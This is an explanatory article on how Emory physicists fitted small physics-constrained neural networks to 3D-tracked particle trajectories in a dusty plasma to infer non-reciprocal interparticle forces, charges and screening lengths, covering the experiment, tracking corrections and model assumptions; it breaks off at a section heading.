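# How Emory physicists used neural networks to measure the forces between particles in a dusty plasma

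## The study and the physics behind it

*Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, describes a way to work out the forces between charged plastic spheres floating in an ionized gas. Wentao Yu, Eslam Abdelaleem, Ilya Nemenman and Justin Burton, physicists at Emory University in Atlanta, filmed between 9 and 18 spheres at a time, reconstructed each one's path in three dimensions, and fitted small neural networks to the paths. The fitted networks give the force that each sphere exerts on every other one and account for more than 99% of the variation in the measured accelerations. Two results conflict with common assumptions in plasma physics. The charge on a sphere did not always grow in proportion to its radius, and the distance over which the force fades depended on the sizes of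 the spheres. The group had earlier released the work as a preprint, *Learning force laws in many-body systems* (2024).

A plasma is a gas in which some of the atoms have lost electrons, leaving negative electrons and positive ions that move freely and let the gas conduct electricity. A dusty plasma, which some specialists call a complex plasma, also contains small solid particles that pick up charge from the electrons and ions around them. *Complex plasma research under microgravity conditions* (Thoma, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) lists planetary rings, comet tails, interstellar clouds and thunderclouds as places where dusty plasma occurs, along with microchip factories, where dust forms during production. The Emory News article *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma* adds the surface of the Moon, where charged dust coats astronauts' suits, and wildfires, where charged soot can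 disturb firefighters' radios.

Physicists also study dusty plasmas as stand-ins for ordinary matter. Like ordinary matter, the particles crystallize, melt and carry waves, but they are large and slow enough for a camera to follow individually, which is very hard to do with the atoms of a liquid. *DustNET* (Wang, Burton et al., 2026), a review whose more than thirty authors include Nemenman, reports that physicists have separate models for charging, transport and waves but no predictive model that joins them across scales.

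### How a particle gets its charge and stays up

The Emory plasma is argon at a pressure of about 1 pascal, a hundred-thousandth of an atmosphere. Yu and colleagues measured 2 to 6 × 10¹³ ions per cubic meter, which means roughly one atom in several million is ionized. The free electrons are much hotter than the ions (1 to 2 electronvolts compared with 0.04) and tens of thousands of times lighter, so they move more than a thousand times faster.

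When a plastic sphere drops into this gas, electrons strike it far more often than ions do and stick to it, so the sphere becomes negatively charged. As its charge grows, it repels more electrons and attracts more ions, until the electron and ion currents balance and the charge stops growing. In the Emory experiments, this happens at around 10,000 electron charges, the top of the 1,000 to 10,000 range that Thoma and colleagues give for micrometer-sized particles.

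The sphere's charge therefore depends on how many ions and electrons are around it and how fast they move. Unlike its mass, its charge changes when it drifts up or down. Experimenters cannot measure the charge by attaching a meter, so they usually rely on theory. In the doctoral thesis *Inferring force laws from many-body systems in dusty plasma by machine learning*, Yu (2024) objects that the theories of charging rest on assumptions that are difficult to test and lead to large errors.

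The sphere's charge also holds it up. Electrons reach the metal electrode at the bottom of the chamber before the ions do, as they do with the sphere, and give the electrode a voltage of 5 to 15 volts negative. A strong electric field in the plasma sheath, the thin layer above the electrode, pushes negative objects upward. A sphere 8 micrometers across, the smallest size in the study, weighs about 4 piconewtons (trillionths of a newton). If it carries 10,000 electron charges, a field of about 2.5 volts per millimeter can support it. The field weakens with height, so each sphere settles where the upward push equals its weight, about 4 millimeters above the electrode, and heavier spheres settle lower.

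### Screening and the ion wake

Two negative spheres repel each other. In empty space the repulsion would follow Coulomb's law and fall with the square of the distance, so that doubling the distance would leave a quarter of the force. A plasma weakens it faster. Electrons thin out around a negative sphere and positive ions gather there, and from far away this cloud cancels part of the sphere's charge. The effect is called screening, and the usual formula for the screened Coulomb force between spheres *i* and *j* is

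F = (A/ρ) × (1/ρ + 1/λ) × e^(−ρ/λ), with A = qᵢqⱼ / 4πε₀.

Here ρ is the distance between the spheres, qᵢ and qⱼ are their charges, and ε₀ is the permittivity of free space, a constant. The screening length, λ, sets how quickly the force weakens with distance. When ρ is much smaller than λ, the formula reduces to Coulomb's law. The force is 74% of its value in empty space at one screening length, 20% at three, and 4% at five. For some pairs of spheres in the Emory study, λ came out a little under half a millimeter, so those spheres barely affect each other once they are 2 or 3 millimeters apart.

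The formula works for a plasma that surrounds each sphere evenly, but in the sheath the ions stream down toward the negative electrode at supersonic speed. As they pass a sphere, its charge bends their paths inward, and they converge underneath it to form a region of extra positive charge called the ion wake. Theorists often model the wake as a single positive charge just below the sphere, which is crude but makes the wake's main effect easy to see.

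### Why Newton's third law survives

When one sphere floats slightly higher than another and off to one side, the lower sphere is close to the upper one's wake. The upper sphere repels the lower one and the wake attracts it, so the net repulsion is weak and can even become an attraction. The lower sphere's own wake is too far below the upper sphere to have much effect, so the lower sphere repels the upper one at nearly full strength. The two effective forces are unequal, and when the lower sphere is attracted, they point in the same direction. Physicists call such forces non-reciprocal. Nemenman explains in Emory News that the leading particle, the one the ions reach first, attracts the trailing one, while the trailing one always repels the leader.

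Newton's third law, under which two bodies always push on each other with equal and opposite force, still holds here once the plasma is included. The wake consists of ions, and when it pulls on the lower sphere, the lower sphere pulls just as hard on the ions and changes the momentum they carry down to the electrode. Suppose the upper sphere and its wake together push the lower one with one unit of force, and the push on the upper sphere is two units the other way. The pair then has a net force of one unit, and the plasma takes up one unit in the opposite direction, so the forces on the spheres, ions, electrons, gas and chamber add up to zero. Thoma and colleagues therefore write that the wake only "apparently" breaks the law, because the particles form an open system.

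A sphere that travels around a closed loop near its neighbors can also return with more energy than it started with, which the electrostatic forces of fixed charges would not allow. The extra energy comes from the flowing ions, and ultimately from the power supply that sustains the plasma.

The Emory researchers compare the spheres to two boats crossing a lake. Each boat makes waves that push or pull on the other, depending on whether the boats travel side by side or one behind the other. A boat in another's wake can be pushed without pushing back, and the water carries away the difference in momentum. Unlike a boat, which makes its wake by moving through the water, a sphere can hang still while the ions move past it.

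Non-reciprocity doubles the number of forces to measure. Fifteen spheres form 105 pairs, and if the two particles in a pair can push on each other with different strengths, there are 210 forces to measure, each of which varies with distance and height. Physicists call a system whose parts all act on one another a many-body system. Earlier experimenters kept the problem manageable by studying particles that moved very little, such as two particles trembling around their resting places or a dust crystal with small vibrations. But experimenters can measure the forces on such a particle only near its resting place. To measure how a force changes with distance, they need particles that roam, and then they have to separate the effects of all the forces acting at once.

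### A neural network as an adjustable function

The Emory group used neural networks to measure the forces between the particles. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. It takes in numbers, here mainly the positions of the spheres, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. It repeats these steps several times to produce an output, here a force. The weights are arbitrary at first, so the output is useless. Training consists of repeatedly comparing the output with measurements and changing the weights slightly to reduce the error.

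Training a neural network is the same kind of operation as fitting a straight line to points on a graph. The line has only two adjustable values, its slope and height, and stays straight whatever the data look like. A large enough network can approximate any continuous curve as closely as needed, which is why Wang and colleagues describe networks as universal function approximators. Fitting the screened Coulomb formula directly to the particles' motion gives the best charges and screening lengths the formula allows, even if the real force has a different shape. Physicists can instead use a network to find the shape first, then check how well the formula matches it.

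The cameras recorded only the particles' positions, so the group had to infer the forces from their motion. By Newton's second law, a particle's acceleration equals the total force on it divided by its mass. The group trained three neural networks together, one for the forces between particles, one for the forces from the surroundings and one for the drag of the gas, until their combined output matched the accelerations in the recordings.

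ChatGPT is also built on neural networks, but it is trained to predict text from a vast collection of writing. The Emory networks do not work with language. The recording of the 15-sphere experiment lasted 49.4 seconds, and the model runs on a desktop computer. Nemenman told Emory News that data are usually scarce when researchers probe something new, so the group had to design networks that could learn from little data. They built known physics into the networks' structure, which took more than a year of weekly meetings. Yu distinguishes this approach from another common use of machine learning in physics, in which a model forecasts what an experiment will do next but leaves the mechanism unexplained.

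### The people and the funding

Burton is an experimentalist who works on dusty plasmas and amorphous materials. Nemenman is a theoretical biophysicist interested in collective motion, such as the movement of cells through the body, and a dusty plasma is simpler to study than a living system. Yu, the first author, was a doctoral student at Emory, with Burton as adviser and Nemenman on the thesis committee. Yu and Burton carried out the experiments. Yu wrote all the code, Abdelaleem, then also a graduate student, reviewed it, and all four developed the machine-learning theory. By the time the paper came out, Yu and Abdelaleem were postdoctoral fellows, Yu at the California Institute of Technology and Abdelaleem at Georgia Tech.

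Developing the method took most of Yu's six years as a doctoral student. Yu, Gogia and Burton presented an early version, *Extracting Dynamical laws in Dusty Plasmas using Machine Learning*, at a meeting of the American Physical Society in March 2021. They trained their models on simulated particles, whose forces they knew, and applied them to the slight trembling of real ones. This was about twice as precise as conventional methods, but only for forces close to a particle's resting position. By 2023, the PNAS paper's four authors had a model that learned from real trajectories. *Inferring force law in many-particle systems using physics-tailored machine learning*, their conference abstract from that year, reported that the model accounted for 99% of the variance in acceleration but failed in some regimes, where the force between two particles depends on others nearby.

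The National Science Foundation paid for most of the work, through a grant that Yu, Gogia and Burton also credited in 2021, and the Simons Foundation contributed. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge a grant from the Department of Energy's fusion program, which the university's press article leaves out. In July 2026, the department gave Burton and Nemenman one of 278 first-phase awards for further work in this line of research, according to Emory News' *Emory receives U.S. Genesis Mission award to speed discovery through AI* (2026). With an astrophysicist at Princeton University and a physicist at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, they want to build a tool that can analyze anything from a 2,000-particle laboratory system to the shock waves of a supernova.

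### From preprint to prize

The study had been public for more than two years by 2026. Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues posted the first preprint on October 8, 2023, under the title *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, and revised it on September 10, 2024 and April 9, 2025. The last revision has the same title as the published paper and a slightly more restrained abstract. The 2024 abstract opens with the idea that the laws of nature may be too complex for human intuition, while the 2025 abstract opens by explaining what a dusty plasma is. The 2025 version also replaces "violations" of common theoretical assumptions with "large deviations" from them.

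PNAS published Yu and colleagues' paper in the summer of 2025, on July 31 according to ScienceBlog's *AI Reveals Hidden Physics in Cosmic Dust* and on August 5 according to a library record. The journal publishes online every day and in weekly issues, so the paper probably appeared online on the earlier date and in an issue on the later one. In a July 2025 press article, Emory presented the study as a rare case of AI discovering new physical laws, a phrase open to dispute. News sites drew on that article for a new wave of coverage in April 2026.

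On March 10, 2026, the National Academy of Sciences announced that the journal's editorial board had given the paper the 2025 Cozzarelli Prize for the physical and mathematical sciences. It was one of six papers chosen from more than 3,600. The academy scheduled the ceremony for April. Some sources give the date as May 2026, which is when the university published its own announcement, Emory News' *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics* (2026). The prize is given for excellence and originality and does not involve repeating the experiment.

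Someone who wanted to repeat it, or to check the published result, would have these tasks, in this order:

1. Float a small number of charged spheres in a plasma and keep them moving.
2. Track every sphere in three dimensions.
3. Decide which physics to build into the networks and what to leave for them to learn.
4. Train the networks on noisy positions and test them on data kept out of the training.
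5. Read off the forces between the spheres.
6. Extract masses, charges and screening lengths from the forces, and check the masses by an independent route.
7. Compare the charges and screening lengths with theory.
8. Try the method on other systems, such as colloids or groups of cells.
9. Judge whether the outcome counts as the discovery of a physical law.

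## Building the experiment and tracking the particles in three dimensions

The spheres float in a vacuum chamber above an aluminum disk electrode 15 centimeters across. The experimenters fill the chamber with argon at about 1 pascal and ionize some of the gas by applying 2 to 7 watts of radio-frequency power to the electrode. The voltage oscillates 13.56 million times a second. Electrons are light enough to follow it, but the much heavier argon ions respond only to its average. The experimenters add spheres by shaking a small reservoir until a few fall out.

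The spheres are made of melamine-formaldehyde, a hard plastic, and have labeled diameters of 8.00, 9.46 or 12.8 micrometers. A 12.8-micrometer sphere is 1.6 times as wide as an 8-micrometer one but weighs four times as much, 1.65 nanograms compared with 0.40. Yu and colleagues mixed the sizes in one plasma to learn how charge and screening length depend on size. Earlier methods for inferring forces from motion treated all particles as identical and gave an average force between them. Even the largest sphere is much smaller than a camera pixel, so the group could not measure size from the images and used each sphere's average height as a stand-in.

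### What the group learned from one and two spheres

In *Extracting Forces from Noisy Dynamics in Dusty Plasmas*, Yu, Cho and Burton (2022) floated one or two spheres in a similar chamber and recorded how they trembled as gas atoms struck them at random. A single sphere strayed only about 50 micrometers from its resting place. Over such a short distance, the force that confines the sphere grows almost in proportion to the displacement, like the force of a spring. The researchers described the motion with six numbers, including the strength of this confining force, the drag of the gas and a weak force that pushes the sphere in circles.

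They trained a neural network and a set of decision trees to estimate these numbers from 400,000 simulated trajectories. The simulations included the slow drift and the camera errors they had found in real recordings. On new simulated trajectories, the models estimated the spring strength and drag about 1.5 times as accurately as a standard analysis of vibration frequencies. To check the models on real spheres, the researchers displaced a sphere with a small magnet outside the chamber, pulled the magnet away in a fraction of a second and watched the sphere settle. The drag and the spring's strength, asymmetry and direction measured from this motion agreed with the models' estimates within the error bars.

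Two spheres push each other apart until the confining force balances their repulsion. The researchers used this balance to calculate the repulsion at the resting distance, and the pair's vibration to calculate how quickly the repulsion changes near that distance. The screened Coulomb formula has two unknowns for a pair of equal spheres, the charge and the screening length, so these two measurements are enough to find both. The charges agreed well with theory, which predicts 16,600 to 19,200 electrons on a 9.46-micrometer sphere and 22,500 to 26,000 on a 12.8-micrometer one. The screening lengths were 1 to 2 millimeters.

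This calculation is very sensitive to small errors. If the formula is right, the steepness of the force F at distance r is

−r × F′(r) / F(r) = 2 + x²/(1 + x), with x = r/λ,

where F′ is the slope of the force. A steepness of 2 means that the force drops by 2% when the distance grows by 1%, as it does in empty space. Screening raises the steepness only to 2.17 when the spheres are half a screening length apart, and to 2.5 when they are a full screening length apart. A small error in the steepness therefore causes a large error in λ. In the 2022 study, Yu and colleagues put the error in charge and screening length at up to ten times the error in the vibration frequency.

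More precise measurements would still not reveal the shape of the force, because many curves have the same height and slope at one point. For example, a force inversely proportional to the distance to the power 2.5 can match the height and slope of a screened Coulomb force at one screening length, but it is more than twice as strong as the screened force at three screening lengths.

The experimenters could adjust the resting distance by changing the gas pressure, but that also changes the charge and the screening length. Comparing spheres of different sizes is also difficult because heavy spheres rest lower, so a difference in charge could come from size or from height. If the spheres roam, a heavy one and a light one pass through the same height at various distances from each other, so the group can compare them at that height.

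### Stirring the spheres with a magnet

At 1 pascal, the gas takes about a second to slow a 12.8-micrometer sphere to roughly a third of its speed, so the motion from a single push would fade within a few seconds. To keep the spheres moving, Yu and colleagues placed a neodymium magnet 7.5 centimeters across inside the electrode. Its field at the height of the spheres is about 0.04 tesla, some 800 times the Earth's.

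This magnetic field is too weak to steer the heavy, slow spheres directly, but it bends the paths of the ions. Yu and Burton (2023), in *3D tracking of particles in a dusty plasma by laser sheet tomography*, explain that the ions have some sideways speed as they stream toward the electrode, so the field deflects them into a swirl that drags the spheres around. In their test, 15 spheres circled about twice a second. Light spheres high in the sheath swung widely, while heavy ones lower down stayed closer to the center, so the distances between spheres kept changing.

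In the PNAS experiments, the spheres moved within a region roughly 10 millimeters wide in each horizontal direction but only 1 millimeter high. The vertical forces that hold them in the sheath are about 100 times as strong as the other forces in the system, and the group inferred only the horizontal forces.

When there were fewer than about nine spheres, they tended to form a crystal that rotated as a whole. Each sphere in a rotating crystal travels in a circle, but its distance from each neighbor hardly changes. A longer recording would repeat the same distances, and the group would be back to measuring each force at a single distance.

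The group used the magnet to supply energy in the PNAS study, but the spheres can also gain energy without it. Yu and Burton tracked 11 spheres at a much lower pressure, 0.1 pascal, where the spheres started bobbing up and down by about a millimeter without any outside push. This bobbing drove a horizontal motion of about 10 millimeters.

### Scanning with a sheet of light

A camera looking down on the spheres records their horizontal positions but not their heights. Experimenters often use several cameras to measure height, but they then have to align the cameras precisely and match each particle's spot in one view to its spot in another. Yu and Burton say that in dense clouds, such methods can follow individual particles for only 30 to 50 frames. They instead used one camera and a moving sheet of laser light, and determined each sphere's height from when it lit up.

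A laser beam strikes a mirror half a meter from the spheres, and lenses spread it into a thin, nearly horizontal sheet. A motor tilts the mirror so that the sheet moves steadily through the spheres and then snaps back to its starting point. The light is spread out enough that its push on the spheres is negligible. A high-speed camera about half a meter above the spheres records the light they scatter.

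In the PNAS study, the sheet covered about 4 millimeters in each sweep and made 200 sweeps a second, while the camera took 8,000 images a second. The spacing of the images follows from these numbers:

- 8,000 images per second ÷ 200 sweeps per second = 40 images per sweep
- 4 millimeters ÷ 40 images = 0.1 millimeters between images

The 40 images make up one three-dimensional picture, or volume, and the camera completes a volume every 5 milliseconds. The 49.4-second recording of 15 spheres therefore contains almost 10,000 volumes, built from about 395,000 images.

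The laser must scan quickly because the spheres move fast. A sphere that circles 3 millimeters from the center twice a second moves about 0.2 millimeters during one sweep. Earlier laser scanners for dusty plasmas made at most 15 sweeps a second. At that rate, the same sphere would move 2.5 millimeters between sweeps, about the average gap between 15 spheres in a region 10 millimeters wide, so software could easily mistake one sphere for another.

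To find the height of the sheet in each image, Yu and Burton stood a right triangle of stiff paper in the middle of the chamber and filmed the line of light across it. The triangle's width changes with height, so the length of the line gives the height of the sheet. The line also looks longer as it gets closer to the camera. To correct for this, they placed a paper rectangle 4 millimeters behind the triangle. The line on the rectangle has the same true length at every height, so they could use it as a ruler. The sheet moved at a constant speed through most of the sweep but not near its ends. In the 2023 tests, the software discarded the first two and last two of the 20 images in each sweep.

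### Locating a sphere within a pixel

The light from a sphere covers about two pixels on the camera's sensor. The open-source program Trackpy finds each bright spot and calculates its center, giving brighter pixels more weight. If a sphere lights up two neighboring pixels and one is three times as bright as the other, the center lies a quarter of the way from the brighter pixel to the dimmer one. *Multi-Particle Tracking in Complex Plasmas Using a Simplified and Compact U-Net* (Dormagen, Klein and colleagues, 2024) describes the same calculation for another dusty plasma experiment.

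The same method gives a sphere's height. The laser sheet has blurred edges and a standard deviation of 0.13 millimeters, which makes it thicker than the 0.1-millimeter gap between images. Each sphere therefore appears in several consecutive images, and its brightness in each one shows where its center lies between them.

Because the spots are so small, their calculated positions cluster around whole-pixel values, an error called pixel-locking. A sphere that moves across many pixels should appear equally often in every part of a pixel, so the group's software corrects the error by spreading out the crowded positions until they are evenly distributed. Slightly defocusing the camera can also reduce pixel-locking, but the Emory exposures are so short that the spots need to stay sharp and bright.

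In the 2022 study, each pixel covered 51 micrometers and the images were 200 micrometers apart in height. After correcting for pixel-locking, Yu and colleagues estimated that they could locate a sphere's center to about 4 micrometers horizontally and 16 vertically. They tested this estimate by filming bright dots moving along a programmed path on a projection screen and comparing the tracked positions with the true ones.

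In the PNAS paper, Yu and colleagues give a much coarser resolution, 50 micrometers horizontally and 100 vertically. These figures match the pixel width of the 2022 setup and its 100-micrometer spacing between images, so they probably describe the spacing of the pixels and images, not the error in locating the spheres' centers.

### Correcting for angles and timing

The laser light fans out from the mirror, so the sheet is slightly tilted whenever it is above or below the mirror's level. A single image can therefore show spheres at different heights. The camera causes another error, called parallax. A sphere closer to the lens appears farther from the middle of the picture than it really is, just as nearby objects look larger. Yu and Burton correct both errors with simple geometry:

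- z = z′ × (y₀ + y′) / y₀
- y = y′ × (z₀ − z) / z₀

Here z is the height and y is the horizontal position along the laser's direction, both measured from the middle of the group of spheres. z′ and y′ are the uncorrected values. The mirror is y₀ = 500 millimeters away and the camera is z₀ = 525 millimeters above. The other horizontal position, x, gets the same correction as y.

For a sphere 5 millimeters from the center and half a millimeter above it, each correction is about 5 micrometers. That is slightly more than the 4-micrometer error in locating the sphere's center, and unlike a random error, it follows the sphere's motion. In one of Yu and Burton's experiments, a sphere moved sideways 0.6 times a second and bobbed up and down 3.9 times a second. Its uncorrected sideways motion also showed faint vibrations at 3.3 and 4.5 times a second, the difference and the sum of the two real frequencies.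 Parallax produces this pattern because it adds an error proportional to the sideways position multiplied by the height. The vibrations disappeared after the correction, but someone looking for forces in the uncorrected data could have mistaken them for a real sideways push.

Spheres at different heights also light up at different moments during a sweep. Two spheres 1 millimeter apart in height appear about 1.25 milliseconds apart. In that time, the sphere circling 3 millimeters from the center travels nearly 50 micrometers, more than ten times the error in locating it. The software uses the positions before and after to estimate where every sphere was in the middle of the sweep, so that all the distances between them refer to the same instant.

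### Keeping the identities straight

Trackpy locates the spheres in every volume without using the previous volume, then links the positions over time into one trajectory per sphere. If two spheres come within about two voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of each other, the program may swap them. In the PNAS setup, two voxels are about 0.1 millimeters horizontally or 0.2 vertically.

Mistaking one particle for another is much worse than a small error in position. If the tracking swaps a light sphere and a heavy one halfway through a recording, each trajectory combines the motions of both, and its average height no longer indicates the size of either. Yu and colleagues consider such mistakes a bigger obstacle to studying many particles than the extra computing time.

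The spheres repel each other, which makes such close encounters less likely. When the group later fitted charges and masses, it used distances of 0.3 to 1.2 millimeters, well outside the range where swaps are likely. Yu and Burton tracked their groups of 11 and 15 spheres for more than 10,000 volumes without losing or confusing any. For harder cases, they suggest using the existing shake-the-box algorithm or comparing the spheres' average brightness, energy and height before and after an encounter. In the PNAS study, the group took special care to separate very close spheres but did not explain how in the paper's description of the method.

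Denser clouds need better ways of finding the particles. Dormagen and colleagues trained neural networks to do this on simulated images with 40 to 350 particles each. Burton's laboratory has also moved on to denser systems, which Li and Burton discussed in a 2024 conference talk, *Dynamics and structure of dense dusty plasmas using 3D tomographic imaging*.

### The five experiments

The PNAS study used five recordings. The last two columns give the standard deviation of the spheres' positions, averaged over all the spheres in a recording. This measures how far a typical sphere strayed from its average position.

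| Number of spheres | Argon pressure (pascals) | Vertical motion (mm) | Horizontal motion (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.060 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.23 |
| 13 | 1.00 | 0.082 | 1.14 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 2.24 |
| 18 | 1.20 | 0.033 | 1.38 |

The horizontal motion is easy to measure. Even in the 9-sphere run, it is about 19 times the stated resolution of 50 micrometers. The vertical motion is smaller than the stated vertical resolution of 0.1 millimeters in three of the five runs, and larger only in the 15-sphere run. If 0.1 millimeters were the error in locating a sphere's center, most of the recordings would contain little usable information about the spheres' vertical motion.

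If the error was 16 micrometers, as in the 2022 study, the vertical measurements look much better. In the 15-sphere run, the spheres' vertical motion was more than seven times this error, so the error would account for less than 2% of the measured variance in height. In the 18-sphere run, the motion was only twice the error, which would account for nearly a quarter of the variance. These percentages are rough because the conditions had changed since 2022. The images were half as far apart, which should help, but the camera took eight times as many per second, so each had less time to collect light. The group's detailed force curves, including those at different heights, come from the 15-sphere run, where the error is smallest relative to the vertical motion.

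A sphere's average height is much more certain than any single measurement of it, because random errors largely cancel over thousands of volumes. In the 15-sphere run, the average heights of some light and heavy spheres differed by about 0.4 millimeters, so their order in the sheath is clear.

The choice of pressures is a weakness of the design. Three runs were at 1.00 pascal, with only one at a lower pressure and one at a higher pressure, so any trend with pressure depends on a single recording at each end. The number of spheres and the plasma conditions also varied from run to run, so the group cannot be sure that pressure alone caused such a trend.

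## Deciding what the neural networks may learn

Yu and colleagues could calculate each sphere's acceleration from its tracked positions, but this showed only the combined effect of all the forces on it. For a group of 15 spheres, they had 30 numbers at any moment, two components of horizontal acceleration for each sphere. Those numbers are not enough to calculate the 210 forces between the spheres. The researchers therefore had to assume that the same rules hold for every pair at every moment, and to decide which parts of those rules to fix in advance.

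### The equation of motion

Yu and colleagues start from Newton's second law. For the horizontal motion of sphere *i*, it reads

aᵢ = Σⱼ fᵢⱼ ρ̂ᵢⱼ + eᵢ − γᵢvᵢ

The left side, aᵢ, is the sphere's horizontal acceleration. The first term on the right adds up the pushes from all the other spheres. For each neighbor *j*, fᵢⱼ is the strength of the push on *i*, and ρ̂ᵢⱼ is an arrow of length 1 that points horizontally from *j* to *i*. fᵢⱼ is positive when *j* repels *i* and negative when it attracts *i*.

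The second term, eᵢ, is the environmental force. It includes the forces from the electric field that keeps the spheres near the middle of the chamber and from the swirling ions that drag them around. The last term is the drag of the argon gas, which acts against the sphere's velocity vᵢ. The drag coefficient γᵢ is larger for small spheres, so they slow down sooner.

All the forces in the equation are reduced forces, meaning forces divided by the mass of the sphere they act on. The group did not know the masses, but it could get reduced forces from the spheres' accelerations without them. If an 8-micrometer sphere and a 12.8-micrometer sphere push each other equally hard, the reduced force on the smaller one is four times as large, because it has a quarter of the mass.

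The equation describes only horizontal motion, but the forces in it also depend on each sphere's height, which affects the sphere's charge and its position relative to its neighbors' ion wakes.

### Three small networks

Each term on the right side of the equation has its own network.

| Network | Inputs | Output | Hidden layers | Adjustable values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair forces | Horizontal separation, both heights, both size identifiers | Reduced force × separation | 3 layers of 32 neurons | 2,337 |
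| Environment | Horizontal position (x and y), height, size identifier | Two components of reduced force | 3 layers of 16 neurons | 658 |
| Drag | Size identifier | Drag coefficient | 2 layers of 16 neurons | 321 |

The size identifier is a sphere's average height over the whole recording. A neuron is one weighted sum in the network's calculation, with an adjustable offset added before the nonlinear step. The hidden layers are the rows of neurons between the inputs and the output. Every neuron receives the results of the whole previous layer, so the pair network's total comes from this sum:

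- First hidden layer: 5 × 32 weights + 32 offsets = 192
- Second and third hidden layers: 2 × (32 × 32 weights + 32 offsets) = 2,112
- Output: 32 weights + 1 offset = 33

Together, the three networks have 3,316 adjustable values. The 15-sphere recording contains about 296,000 components of acceleration, or almost 90 for each adjustable value. The number of independent measurements per value is smaller, because a sphere's acceleration changes little from one volume to the next.

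One pair network computes the forces for every pair of spheres. The software runs it twice per pair, once for each sphere, swapping the order of the heights and identifiers. The two results can differ, which lets the model represent non-reciprocal forces. For 15 spheres, the software runs the network 210 times per volume. A larger group needs more computing time but no more weights.

The pair network's output is the reduced force multiplied by the distance between the particles. At short range, the force between two charges varies as the inverse square of the distance, so it is 16 times as strong at 0.3 millimeters as at 1.2. The product of force and distance is only four times as large, and a small network can fit this gentler curve more easily.

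A single large network could in principle replace all three, taking the 45 coordinates of the 15 spheres and returning their 30 horizontal accelerations. Ruiz-Garcia, Barriuso G. and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering dynamic laws from observations*, considered such a network for self-propelled particles and rejected it. It would be very hard to train and would work only for a fixed number of particles. Even if it predicted the motion well, physicists probably couldn't extract the separate forces from it.

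### Why the networks need different inputs

Training compares only the total force with the measured acceleration. If the environment network overestimates a force and the drag network cancels the excess, the total is still right, so a good fit does not prove that each term is right. To limit such cancellation, Yu and colleagues gave each network as few inputs as possible, with little overlap between networks.

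The pair network receives the separation of two spheres but not their horizontal positions. The trap pulls a sphere harder the farther it is from the middle, and the pair network can't calculate that distance from its inputs. If it received the positions, it could reproduce much of the trap's pull as a set of pushes from neighbors. The environment network receives no information about the neighbors, and neither of these networks receives the velocity, on which the drag depends.

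None of the networks receives the time as an input. In *Decomposing heterogeneous dynamical systems with graph neural networks*, Allier, Schneider and colleagues (2024) point out that a network given both a particle's position and the time can learn that particle's behavior separately from the others'. It could then match the recorded motion without learning any general rule about forces.

Giving the networks different inputs does not remove every ambiguity. If all the spheres circled the center at the same steady rate, each sphere's velocity would depend only on its position, and the environment network could reproduce the drag exactly without receiving the velocity. The pair and environment networks can also learn extra forces that cancel each other. If every pair repelled with a reduced force proportional to its separation, the pushes on each sphere would add up to a push away from the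 group's common center. As long as that center stayed still, an equal inward pull from the environment network would cancel this push, and the spheres would move as if neither force existed.

Irregular motion reduces both problems. When a sphere passes through the same place at different speeds, its drag changes but the environmental force does not. When it passes through with its neighbors in a different arrangement, only the pair forces change. The stirred plasma provides much of this variety, since the spheres keep disturbing each other's orbits. The kind of false pair force just described would also be easy to notice, because it would get stronger with distance, while screening should make a real one weaker.

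### Average height as a label for size

The spheres differ in mass and charge, so the networks need an input that distinguishes one sphere from another. Mass would be ideal, but it was one of the unknowns, so Yu and colleagues used each sphere's average height.

A heavier sphere also carries more charge, but not enough to make up for its weight. A sphere with four times the mass of a lighter one needs four times the upward force to float. If charge grows in proportion to radius, as the simplest theory predicts, the heavier sphere has only 1.6 times the charge, so it sinks to where the field is stronger.

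Heavier spheres sit lower whenever charge grows more slowly than mass (a charge exponent below 1), whether or not that theory holds. All the exponents the group later found were below 1, so the choice of label did not force the charges to follow the theory, which the group later questioned.

Average height ranks the spheres by mass but doesn't give their masses. A height difference of 0.1 millimeters may correspond to a large difference in mass in one part of the sheath and a small one in another. The networks can learn this relationship from the spheres' motion. The drag network converts a sphere's average height into a drag coefficient, from which the group could calculate the sphere's size.

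Spheres with nearly the same average height have nearly the same label, so the smooth functions that the networks learn will give them nearly the same properties. If one of these spheres had an unusual charge for its mass, the model could miss the difference.

The identifier is also closely related to the sphere's current height, another input, because heavier spheres stay lower in the sheath most of the time. The networks can separate the effect of size from that of height only where spheres of different sizes pass through the same heights. In the 15-sphere run, the average heights of some light and heavy spheres differed by 0.4 millimeters, while a typical sphere strayed about 0.12 millimeters from its average. Spheres that far apart in size would rarely have been at the same height, so comparing them at one height relies partly on the networks interpolating from spheres of intermediate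 size.

### What the design fixed in advance

In the conference abstract *Infer force laws in many-body dusty plasma systems*, Yu, Burton and colleagues describe a model into which physicists can build known physics "step by step". Each added assumption leaves fewer possible force laws, so a shorter recording is enough to choose among them. But if an assumption is wrong, the model cannot find the correct law. At best, it will fit the data badly. The Emory design contains these assumptions:

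- **Forces act in pairs and add up.** The push of one sphere on another does not depend on where the other spheres are.
- **Each pair force points along the horizontal line between the two spheres.** It can attract or repel but cannot push sideways, and its strength is the same in every horizontal direction.
- **Drag is proportional to speed.** For a given sphere, the drag coefficient is the same everywhere in the plasma.
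- **Two identical spheres at the same height push each other equally hard.** Swapping their order leaves the pair network's inputs unchanged, so it must give the same output.
- **Forces depend only on present conditions.** They do not depend on where the spheres were earlier, and the rules stay the same throughout the recording.

The drag assumption is the safest, because a well-established theory of drag in thin gases predicts it. The assumption about direction is less certain in this experiment because the magnet makes the ions swirl as they stream down, which could carry a sphere's wake slightly to one side. The wake would then pull a neighbor sideways, and the force would depend on which side of the sphere the neighbor was on. The pair network cannot represent either effect.

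The last assumption also has a known exception. A sphere needs time to collect or lose electrons after it moves to a new height, and Yu and colleagues attribute the spontaneous bobbing of spheres at low pressure to this delay. Their model has no such delay in the horizontal forces.

The model makes identical spheres at equal heights push each other equally, so finding equal forces between them is not evidence about the plasma. Two spheres of different sizes at the same height have different identifiers, so the network can return any two forces for them, and equal and opposite forces would be a finding.

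### When a third sphere matters

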